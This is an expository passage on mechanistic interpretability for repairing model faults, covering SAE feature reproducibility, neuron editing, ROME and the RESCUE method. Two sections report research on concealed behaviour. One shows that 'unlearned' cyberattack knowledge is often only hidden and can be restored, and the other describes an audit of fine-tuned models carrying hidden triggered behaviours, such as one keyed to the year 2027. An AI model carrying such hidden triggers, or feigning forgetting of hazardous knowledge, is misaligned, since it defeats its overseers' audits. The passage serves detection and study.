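Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features, which an engineer would check first, were less reproducible than features picked at random. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set that feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Over the whole dictionary, however, important features were slightly more reproducible than unimportant ones, so these results are compatible with the earlier study.

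Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few enormous activations, which put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. Many SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features (a TopK rule), and such an SAE can rebuild one direction in endless ways. Call the direction v, and let u be some direction perpendicular to it. The dictionary might contain these two features:

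- 0.28v + 0.96u
- 0.28v − 0.96u

With both at strength 50, the u parts cancel and the sum is 28v. Setting the second to zero leaves 14v + 48u, which gives the model a large signal along u that the original sum didn't contain. The model's predictions get much worse and the feature looks vital, but the damage comes from how this dictionary divided up v, and a dictionary trained from another seed would divide it differently. In four models, the parts outside v accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from ablating the top features.

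The two Gemma 2 models tested didn't have this problem. In those models, the dominant direction held less of the variance, and 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had matches. The ranking also measured effects on ordinary text, whereas a search that subtracts a passing input from a similar failing one should remove much of a signal equally strong in both.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change which feature is blamed for a fault. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text, and a larger SAE had separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text.

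Every piece of a split feature may be accurate, yet the split can still mislead a fault search. The snow feature in the husky example was active on 100 failures and 20 passes, for an Ochiai score of 0.91. Suppose a larger dictionary splits it evenly into snow on the ground and snow on trees. Each half is active on 50 failures and 10 passes:

50 / √(100 × 60) ≈ 0.65

The harmless pine feature, at 0.67, now ranks first.

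Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It worked on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the signal. This arrangement suits the SAE's training objective because one active feature can replace two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

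If a dictionary had absorbed snow into a feature for snowmen, an engineer could eliminate most of the husky errors by ablating the snow feature, but the classifier would still call a husky next to a snowman a wolf.

Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries don't eventually settle on a final list of indivisible features. When they trained a second SAE on the directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary, it broke many of them into recognizable parts. A feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among other things. If ablating that feature fixed a failure, the cause might be any of those parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, though, so these breakdowns are partial.

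*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers the best evidence that dictionary features are stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas principal components, a standard alternative, shared at most 15%.

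Peng and colleagues also suspect that splitting comes largely from allowing too few active features at once. As their dictionaries grew, the feature for text beginning with "a" became less accurate and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest. Dictionary features can also be polysemantic themselves. One feature in the 4,096-entry dictionary responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers toy franchise, while the largest dictionary separated the two.

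These results make a stable core of features plausible. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The results also come from text-embedding models. A rare fault may well involve a feature outside that core.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The feature responsible for a fault may also be missing from the dictionary. The reconstruction error is the original activation minus the SAE's output. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) calls part of this error "dark matter", on the hypothesis that much of the error consists of ordinary linear features that the SAE failed to learn.

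Leask and colleagues found that a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary half the size had nothing similar. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. An engineer using the smaller dictionary to investigate a failure involving "make sure" would not find the relevant feature among the possible causes.

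The usual quality score for an SAE, the share of variance it explains, can hide large gaps. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97% of the total. Delisle and Tan found almost exactly this in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A more useful check for debugging is to run the failing input with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. If the failure disappears, some of its cause probably lies in what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

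In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. They proved that it recovers the true features if they are so rare that two almost never occur together, and that it generally fails otherwise.

One of their examples has the same geometry as the layer with fur, snow and grass at 120 degrees to one another. If fur is present at 0.7, snow at 0.5 and grass at 0.3, the best SAE of this kind reports the following strengths:

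- fur: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- snow: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- grass: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0

The snow feature is missing from the result. Some loss is unavoidable because equal amounts of the three features cancel out, but 0.4 of fur and 0.2 of snow would have described the same vector exactly and kept snow as a possible cause. Real SAEs have biases and separate encoders, so they may do better, but faults like the husky one arise when features occur together, which is the hard case for the theory.

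### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out the correction for running many tests at once, and it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness and a worse one. It takes an untrained version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and finds internal signals that correlate with whether a film review is positive.

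Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of features and used the descriptions to judge which highlighted words really activated each one. In the largest model, the accuracy scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

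A likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network can preserve. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't show that SAEs capture what a trained model has learned. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs fail to capture it. They tested one family of models, and in the smallest model, features from the trained version did score higher. Still, features from a random network can have readable descriptions even though the network can't have learned a fault, so a readable description is weak evidence that a feature caused one.

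Retraining the SAE is a better check than scoring its feature descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had descriptions that scored well.

Chance findings have a more standard remedy. If you test 32,768 irrelevant features against a label, accepting any with a one-in-twenty chance of being a fluke, you should expect about 1,600 false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, dealt with this by using knockoffs. The method makes a fake copy of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the label. A classifier then sees the real and fake features together, and each real one gets the score

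W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its fake|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to do worse than its fake as better, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries. Of 512 features from Pythia-70M, 129 (25.2%) were selected as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews.

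Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal for the task, which goes too far. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so some of them may carry signal, and a feature irrelevant to film reviews may still be useful for something else. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a fault may involve a rare one. For fault localization, the labels would be "failed" and "passed". If the pine feature predicts failure only because pine appears alongside snow, the method should drop it, provided that snow is also among the candidates. Selection would still show only that a feature is associated with the failures, not that it causes them.

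The second problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. Better statistics can't solve this. For example, two dictionaries can have different features but the same reconstruction error, and more data of the same kind may never favour one over the other.

### Useful without being unique

Someone who wants to repair a fault may not need a unique explanation. Paulo and Belrose themselves conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Two dictionaries can also contain different features that span the same subspace. If a pair of features from each dictionary spans the same plane, removing that plane from the activations makes the same edit whichever pair is used.

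Gerasimov and colleagues found that when they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same region as those from another. In an artificial test, they packed 20 true features into two dimensions. The SAEs found the two-dimensional region, but the individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a feature an engineer suspects disappears when she retrains the SAE, she could therefore check whether the region it lay in is still there. But removing the whole region would also remove every other feature in it.

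A causal test can support a single feature regardless of how it was found. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the feature's "starts with S" component, ablating the rest had no significant effect. This is good evidence about one feature in one dictionary, and it would hold even if no other SAE had learned the same feature.

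But ablating the cancelling features in GPT-2 did a great deal of damage for reasons that had little to do with the model, so damage alone is not a reliable causal test. An ablation is more convincing evidence if it cures a particular failure and leaves other behaviour intact, since random disruption seldom does that. Even then, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the feature may be only one of several sufficient causes, because networks often contain redundant pathways.

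Training methods can also make dictionaries more stable. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the total strength of the active features. In the earlier example, the cancelling pair needs a total strength of 100 to produce 28v, while a single feature along v needs only 28, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Over whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

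The choice of SAE makes a large difference too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on GPT-2, each with about 60 features active at a time:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a strength penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable dictionary also leaves the most out, so an engineer who picks it is less likely to blame an unstable feature but more likely to miss the cause of a fault. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting the features that recurred across many runs and building a new dictionary from them, but that requires training many SAEs. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

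Training on more activations also makes features more reproducible, though the usual scores may not show it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features in one Gemma 2 dictionary strictly matched it, compared with 29% at 50 million. They recommend checking reproducibility whenever a claim concerns individual features, which includes blaming a feature for a fault.

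### Whether neurons do better

Neurons pass the original test easily, because nobody has to train anything to find them. Neuron 500 in layer 12 has the same weights no matter who studies it. This helps when an engineer has to justify a diagnosis to someone else, but it isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since the neurons of a randomly initialized network are just as fixed. A ranking of neurons can also change with the method, as it did when Arora and colleagues switched to a different kind of attribution.

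Paulo and Belrose point out that the hidden units of an SAE have no natural order. The same is true of an MLP block, where swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the block computes. So if the network itself is retrained, its neuron 500 has no special connection to neuron 500 in the old network, and there may be no neuron that does the same job. When Cammarata retrained an image classifier with a much narrower layer, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors.

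Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and retrained only the SAE, so their 30% figure can't be used to compare the stability of features with that of neurons. A fair test would be to train the same model from several seeds and count how many neurons recur, matching them by their activations on the same text. Their weight vectors aren't directly comparable, because the residual streams of separately trained models have different axes.

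Retraining a network may move or remove its fault, so a different unit may be responsible afterward. If only the SAE has changed, the network still has the same fault, and any difference in the diagnosis comes from the SAE. Neurons don't depend on the SAE, so they are the steadier choice for diagnosing one particular model. They can also be tracked through fine-tuning, because it starts from the existing weights. Shone and Dunlap relied on this when they compared each neuron with itself before and after. An engineer who trains the next model from scratch will have to repeat the search, whether she first used neurons or SAE features.

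## Whether repairing single neurons can work

Once a search has identified a neuron, an engineer still has to decide what to change about it. Setting it to zero removes everything it does, but she can also change its input weights, bias or output vector, either fully or partly.

### Removing one response from a neuron

Suppose the husky classifier has a neuron that promotes "wolf" and responds to both long muzzles and snow. The response to muzzles is useful, and the response to snow is the fault. Let w be the neuron's input weights, and let u and v be the directions of the snow and muzzle features in its input, each of length 1. The engineer replaces w with

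w′ = w − (w · u)u

Snow at strength 1 used to add w · u to the neuron's total. It now adds (w · u) − (w · u)(u · u), which is zero. The amount that muzzles add changes by

−(w · u)(u · v)

Removing the neuron's response to snow doesn't change its response to muzzles if the two directions are perpendicular. For example, if the snow direction is u = (1, 0), the muzzle direction is v = (0, 1) and the neuron's weights are w = (0.8, 0.6), the new weights are (0, 0.6). The neuron stops responding to snow, and its response to muzzles stays at 0.6. If the directions overlapped by 0.2, the response to muzzles would fall by 0.16.

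By the squared-cosine rule, projecting snow out of the whole layer would weaken the muzzle signal by only 4% at that overlap, but every later neuron would lose its snow signal. The input-weight edit leaves snow in the layer, so the classifier can still use it to recognize ski slopes.

The engineer has to know u, though, and a bad estimate can ruin the edit:

| Edit | Response to snow | Response to muzzles |
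|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Zero the neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the true snow direction | 0 | 0.60 |
| Remove a direction 30° off, towards muzzles | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Remove a direction 30° off, away from muzzles | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Removing an estimate that leans towards muzzles nearly switches the neuron off, because the estimate lies almost along w. Removing one that leans the other way leaves more than half of the fault in place.

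An edit based on a perfect estimate can still do harm if the neuron is useful for detecting a combination. With a bias of −1, the original neuron is active only when snow and a muzzle occur together (0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4). After the edit, the sum stays below zero on such an input and the neuron no longer activates, so the classifier loses a detector for wolves in snow. Gated neurons have two sets of input weights, and the engineer has to edit both to remove the dependence on snow completely. If she edits only the input vector, snow alone no longer activates the neuron, but it can still open the gate and strengthen the response to a muzzle.

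The repair changes only one neuron, but describing it requires mentioning a feature. People who disagree about whether the fault lies in neurons or features could therefore still agree on this exact edit.

### Facts that many neurons support

Editing one neuron fixes the classifier only if that neuron causes most of the fault. That seems to be unusual for factual recall in language models, where making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, and they conclude that the model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths at once. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of their work, reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons.

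Suppose a model prefers a wrong answer to the right one by 3 logits, and 60 neurons each contribute 0.1 to that preference. Zeroing one of them leaves a lead of 2.9. An engineer would have to zero more than 30 of them to change the answer.

She could instead change one neuron's output vector so that it contributes −3 rather than 0.1, which would be just enough to change the answer. But on every other input that activates the neuron to the same degree, its contribution would also be reversed and 30 times as large. The other 59 neurons would still contribute to the wrong answer, so the mistake would return whenever the question was worded in a way that didn't activate the altered neuron.

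Removing the support for a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee a right one. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another major Latin American writer. The remaining cues still pointed to an author of that kind. According to 新智元, they suggested that some hallucinations may arise this way, with a plausible substitute replacing a missing fact. Ablation can therefore correct a mistake only if the rest of the network already favours the correct answer.

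### Unlearning that hides knowledge

A repair can counteract something without removing it, as attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge show. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks, and found that most methods appeared to hide the knowledge. They drew their test from a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training.

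Some of the methods hid the answers by disrupting the model's internal calculations whenever text about cybersecurity appeared, like a backdoor triggered by that text. Four others let the calculation go ahead and suppressed the answer near the end. In those models, a group of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became more active, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

In a few of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, correcting a direction worked better than restoring individual neurons. Training had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction, and removing that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. So, depending on the method, recent training can create a fault confined to a small set of neurons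 or to a single direction, even if the underlying knowledge is spread widely.

The finding fits evidence from models' behavior. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be inferred from those used in retraining, recovered to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. An engineer who repairs a fault should expect the same problem. If she tests the repair only on the original failing inputs, she can't tell whether she removed the cause or only hid the fault.

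Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This reuse helped in a blind audit of 68 fine-tuned models, 58 of which had some hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, as the auditor, identified the behaviour in 40% of attempts when it could see only the models' outputs. The rate rose to 61% when it could also push the models along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it had readings from neurons as well. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor identified it all three times when it had neuron readings.

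Deleting a neuron that fine-tuning has reused for bad behaviour is risky, because the neuron still has its old function. Resetting its weights to their base-model values is a narrower repair. It undoes only the changes fine-tuning made to that neuron, though some of those changes may have been useful.

### Editing somewhere other than the cause

An edit can change a model's answer without touching the cause of the mistake, as the rewritten neuron that pushes 30 times as hard illustrates. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for facts. At the time, researchers located a fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. Then they copied internal activations from the clean run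 into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restored the answer.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, an editing method, to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits there should work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

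Those percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. It also means the researchers could overwrite a fact at almost any layer. They repeated the study with other editing methods, models and datasets, and got similar results. In a version of the task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, where the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise, tracing predicted success to some extent. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

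Later work supports the gap between cause and repair site, but also shows its limits. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap among individual neurons, whereas SHARPEN could repair a backdoor through the neurons it had ranked highest but not through randomly chosen ones. ROME can override a fact from nearly any layer because it can change the output vector of every neuron in that layer, while SHARPEN could adjust only the few neurons it had chosen. Location matters more for smaller edits, and an edit to one neuron is among the smallest possible.

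### How one repair disturbs another

ROME's formula also makes it possible to calculate what an edit does to everything else. Let k be the list of neuron activations in an MLP block when the model processes a fact, and W the down projection, the matrix of output vectors. The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is a single vector in the residual stream, pointing in the direction of the desired change, and C records how the neurons' activations vary together over many inputs. Every neuron's output vector moves along Λ, by an amount that depends on the neuron's part in the pattern k. The edit spans a whole layer of neurons, but the pattern is what defines it.

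Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens after a series of such edits. If edit i changes the block's output for its own fact by δ_i, the output for some other fact j changes by the sum

Σ p(k_i, k_j) δ_i

with

p(k_i, k_j) = (C⁻¹k_i · k_j) / (C⁻¹k_i · k_i)

The coefficient p is the share of the change that leaks from one fact to the other. It is zero only if the two activation patterns are perpendicular after whitening, a transformation that makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Hu and colleagues measured p in six families of language model and found some leakage in every layer of every model. The values clustered sharply around zero, with a few much larger ones, and were closer to zero in larger models.

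Small disturbances can add up. If 100 edits each have a p of 0.05 with some fact, and all of them push its output the same way, the total disturbance is five times as large as a single edit. Hu and colleagues argue that this accumulation is the fundamental reason methods like ROME wreck a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. They describe the growth as linear, which may be too pessimistic, since the values of p average zero and many of the disturbances should cancel. With random signs, the same 100 edits would produce a disturbance about half the size of one edit. Rare large values of p could still seriously damage particular facts. Earlier repairs are more exposed than later ones because more edits follow that can disturb them.

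Hu and colleagues call the overlap between patterns knowledge superposition, but two facts can also overlap simply because they are related. One would expect facts about Paris and Marseille to share some neurons in any sensible network.

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate exactly how much patching a single neuron disturbs other inputs. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the failing input activates them at (3, 1), and an input the model handles correctly activates them at (1, −3). These patterns are perpendicular, and if they are the only two, they stay perpendicular after whitening, so ROME's edit doesn't change the layer's output on the correct input. If the engineer instead makes the whole correction through neuron 1's output vector, the leak is 1/3, the ratio of the neuron's activation on the correct input to its activation on the failing one. For neuron 2 the ratio is −3, so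 the patch would change the output on the correct input three times as much as on the failing one, in the opposite direction.

Patching one output vector therefore avoids side effects only if the neuron is inactive on everything except the failing inputs. This condition is stricter than monosemanticity, and the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel doesn't meet it.

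### RESCUE

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap between a fault's cause and the place to repair it by searching directly for parts of a model whose removal corrects its mistakes. The researchers worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mainly on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For each problem a model got wrong, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected the faulty solution with as few changes as it could. The researchers also kept a set of problems the model had solved correctly, to check whether the removals did damage.

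The parts they could remove were rows of the three weight matrices in each MLP block. A row of the gate matrix is one neuron's gate vector, and a row of the "up" matrix is one neuron's input vector. Removing either row switches the neuron off, because it makes one of the two factors in the neuron's activation zero. An eighth of the candidates in Llama were rows of the down projection, which do not correspond to single neurons. Each of these rows combines what all the neurons in the block contribute to one coordinate of the residual stream, so removing it stops the entire block from writing to that coordinate.

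The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a mask that decides which rows stay open. It starts with the corrected solutions and closes rows if that makes those solutions more likely without making the model's own correct solutions less likely. Because each row is either open or closed, the mask provides no gradient for training. A straight-through estimator gets around this by using the all-or-nothing mask to run the model and a smooth version of it to calculate gradients.

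A mask trained on someone else's text may miss parts that matter only when the model writes freely. In the next stage, the masked model therefore writes four solutions to each problem. Each gets a reward r for its final answer and its reasoning, which the method converts into an advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the four) / (their standard deviation)

If two solutions score 1 and two score 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Training adjusts the mask to make solutions with positive advantages more likely. It accepts a change only if the change meets its requirements on both the failing problems and the correct ones. A pruning stage then reopens rows in groups and leaves them open if accuracy holds up. Finally, the researchers switch the selected rows back on and fine-tune only those rows.

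For a mixed set of maths mistakes in Llama, the search selected 1.40% of the rows. Closing them raised accuracy on the set from 6.0% to 69.0%, and fine-tuning them raised it to 75.5%. However, these figures cover the full set, and three quarters of the set was training data. A model that learned every training problem and failed every other one would score 75%. The public benchmarks, which share no problems with the repair data, give a better idea of what the repair achieved:

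| Test | Held out | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths repair set | one quarter | 6.0% | 75.5% | 0% | 53.5% |
| GSM8K | all | 73% | 77% | 80% | 91% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | all | 48% | 47% | 75% | 78% |
| Medical repair set | one quarter | 0% | 81.0% | 3.0% | 78.5% |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | all | 59% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Repair eliminated more than half of Qwen's errors on GSM8K and about 15% of Llama's. The medical repairs corrected the answers to most questions in their own sets but had almost no effect on new questions, so they mostly fixed individual answers rather than a wider fault.

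Liu and colleagues report that RESCUE kept an average of 99.4% of the models' performance on eight unrelated benchmarks across 20 repairs, half of which each targeted one narrow kind of maths mistake. Llama kept about 98% after the mixed maths repair and about 96% after the medical repair. The mixed maths repair also lowered its score on multi-step arithmetic from 73% to 68%, even though it targeted mathematical reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA harmed Llama far more, cutting its score on GSM8K to 50% and on multi-step arithmetic to 38%.

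To check that the choice of rows mattered, the researchers put random sets of rows of the same size through the same training. They used ten random sets for each of two narrow kinds of mistake in each model. Closing the random rows gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE's rows. Arachne's random baseline had failed similarly. But the researchers didn't run these controls on the mixed sets, and they didn't fine-tune the random rows. RESCUE may have done less damage than LoRA partly because it changed fewer parameters, regardless of which ones.

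In another check, the researchers had Gemini reword 100 problems for each of five kinds of mistake per model, then closed the rows they had found using the original wording. Accuracy rose in all ten cases, by an average of 46 points in Llama and 15 in Qwen. Each reworded problem kept the numbers and answer of an original, so the check tests repairs on new wording but not on new problems. On one kind of problem, closing the rows found with the original wording raised Qwen's accuracy only from 17% to 25%, while repeating the whole search on the reworded versions raised it to 95%, which suggests that some of those rows were tied to the wording. On another kind, rewording alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 2% to 28%, so some of those mistakes were not very stable even before the repair.

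Repairs made one after another held up fairly well. After five in a row, no earlier repair had lost more than 8 points, although Llama's score on MATH-500 fell from 48% to 42%. Five repairs are too few to test Hu and colleagues' warning, because their examples broke down after dozens or hundreds of repairs.

RESCUE is not a single-neuron method, since 1.4% of the rows in Llama is about 14,700. That small percentage is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that even one fact can depend on hundreds of neurons.

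### Single neurons linked to hallucination

Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with *H-Neurons*, a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues that links hallucinations to individual neurons. Such a link is useful for detection, since a neuron's activity can predict a failure without causing it, but for the same reason it is weaker support for repair. Even when each neuron in a group can be identified, editing any one of them may not be enough.

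Researchers often try to settle the matter by changing the neurons' activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that edits work better where the link is stronger, that the same change is impossible elsewhere, or that these neurons are the best place to make it. Hallucination poses a further difficulty, as the Borges example illustrates. A neuron that promotes confident answers might contribute to thousands of different false statements. Weakening it could make the model answer "I don't know" more often, and might also stop it from giving some correct answers, but it wouldn't supply any of the missing facts.

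### When one neuron is enough

Some behaviours depend heavily on one neuron. Arora and colleagues could switch Llama's answer between a state and its capital on most of their 50 questions by scaling one neuron in layer 23. If the model kept answering "Texas" when asked for the capital, and that neuron were responsible, repairing it alone would be reasonable. An engineer can check by ablating the neuron and seeing how much of the failure remains. If most of it does, the repair has to include more neurons, however high this one ranks.

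If a single neuron does cause the failure and is active only on failing inputs, she can rewrite its output vector. If the neuron has other uses, she should edit its input weights instead, provided she can find a direction that separates the failing inputs from the rest. For the John neuron, that direction would have to be present when the question is about another password cracker and absent when it is about John the Ripper or the Gospel of John. Without such a direction, any edit strong enough to fix the failure will damage something else.

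When many neurons share the fault, the engineer can apply the same input-weight edit to each of them. If W_in is the matrix whose rows are the input weights of all the neurons in a block, editing every row gives

W_in′ = W_in − (W_in u)uᵀ

and for any input x,

W_in′x = W_in(x − (u · x)u)

The right-hand side is what the original neurons would compute if direction u were removed from their input. Editing every neuron in a block is therefore the same as removing the feature from the block's input. Single-neuron repairs, whole-block edits and the edits in between all use the same u and differ only in how many neurons they change.

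To choose, the engineer can start with the neuron that contributes most to the failure, remove its response to u, and then do the same for further neurons in order of their contribution. After each step she tests new failing inputs, reworded ones, and correct inputs on which the same feature is useful, such as the ski slopes. If the failures stop after one neuron, she has a single-neuron repair. If they stop only after several hundred, the list of neurons mainly records where she made the edit, and the feature describes the fault more usefully. If the network starts to get the ski slopes wrong before it gets the huskies right, the useful and harmful effects of snow pass through the same neurons, and she will have to make the repair further downstream.
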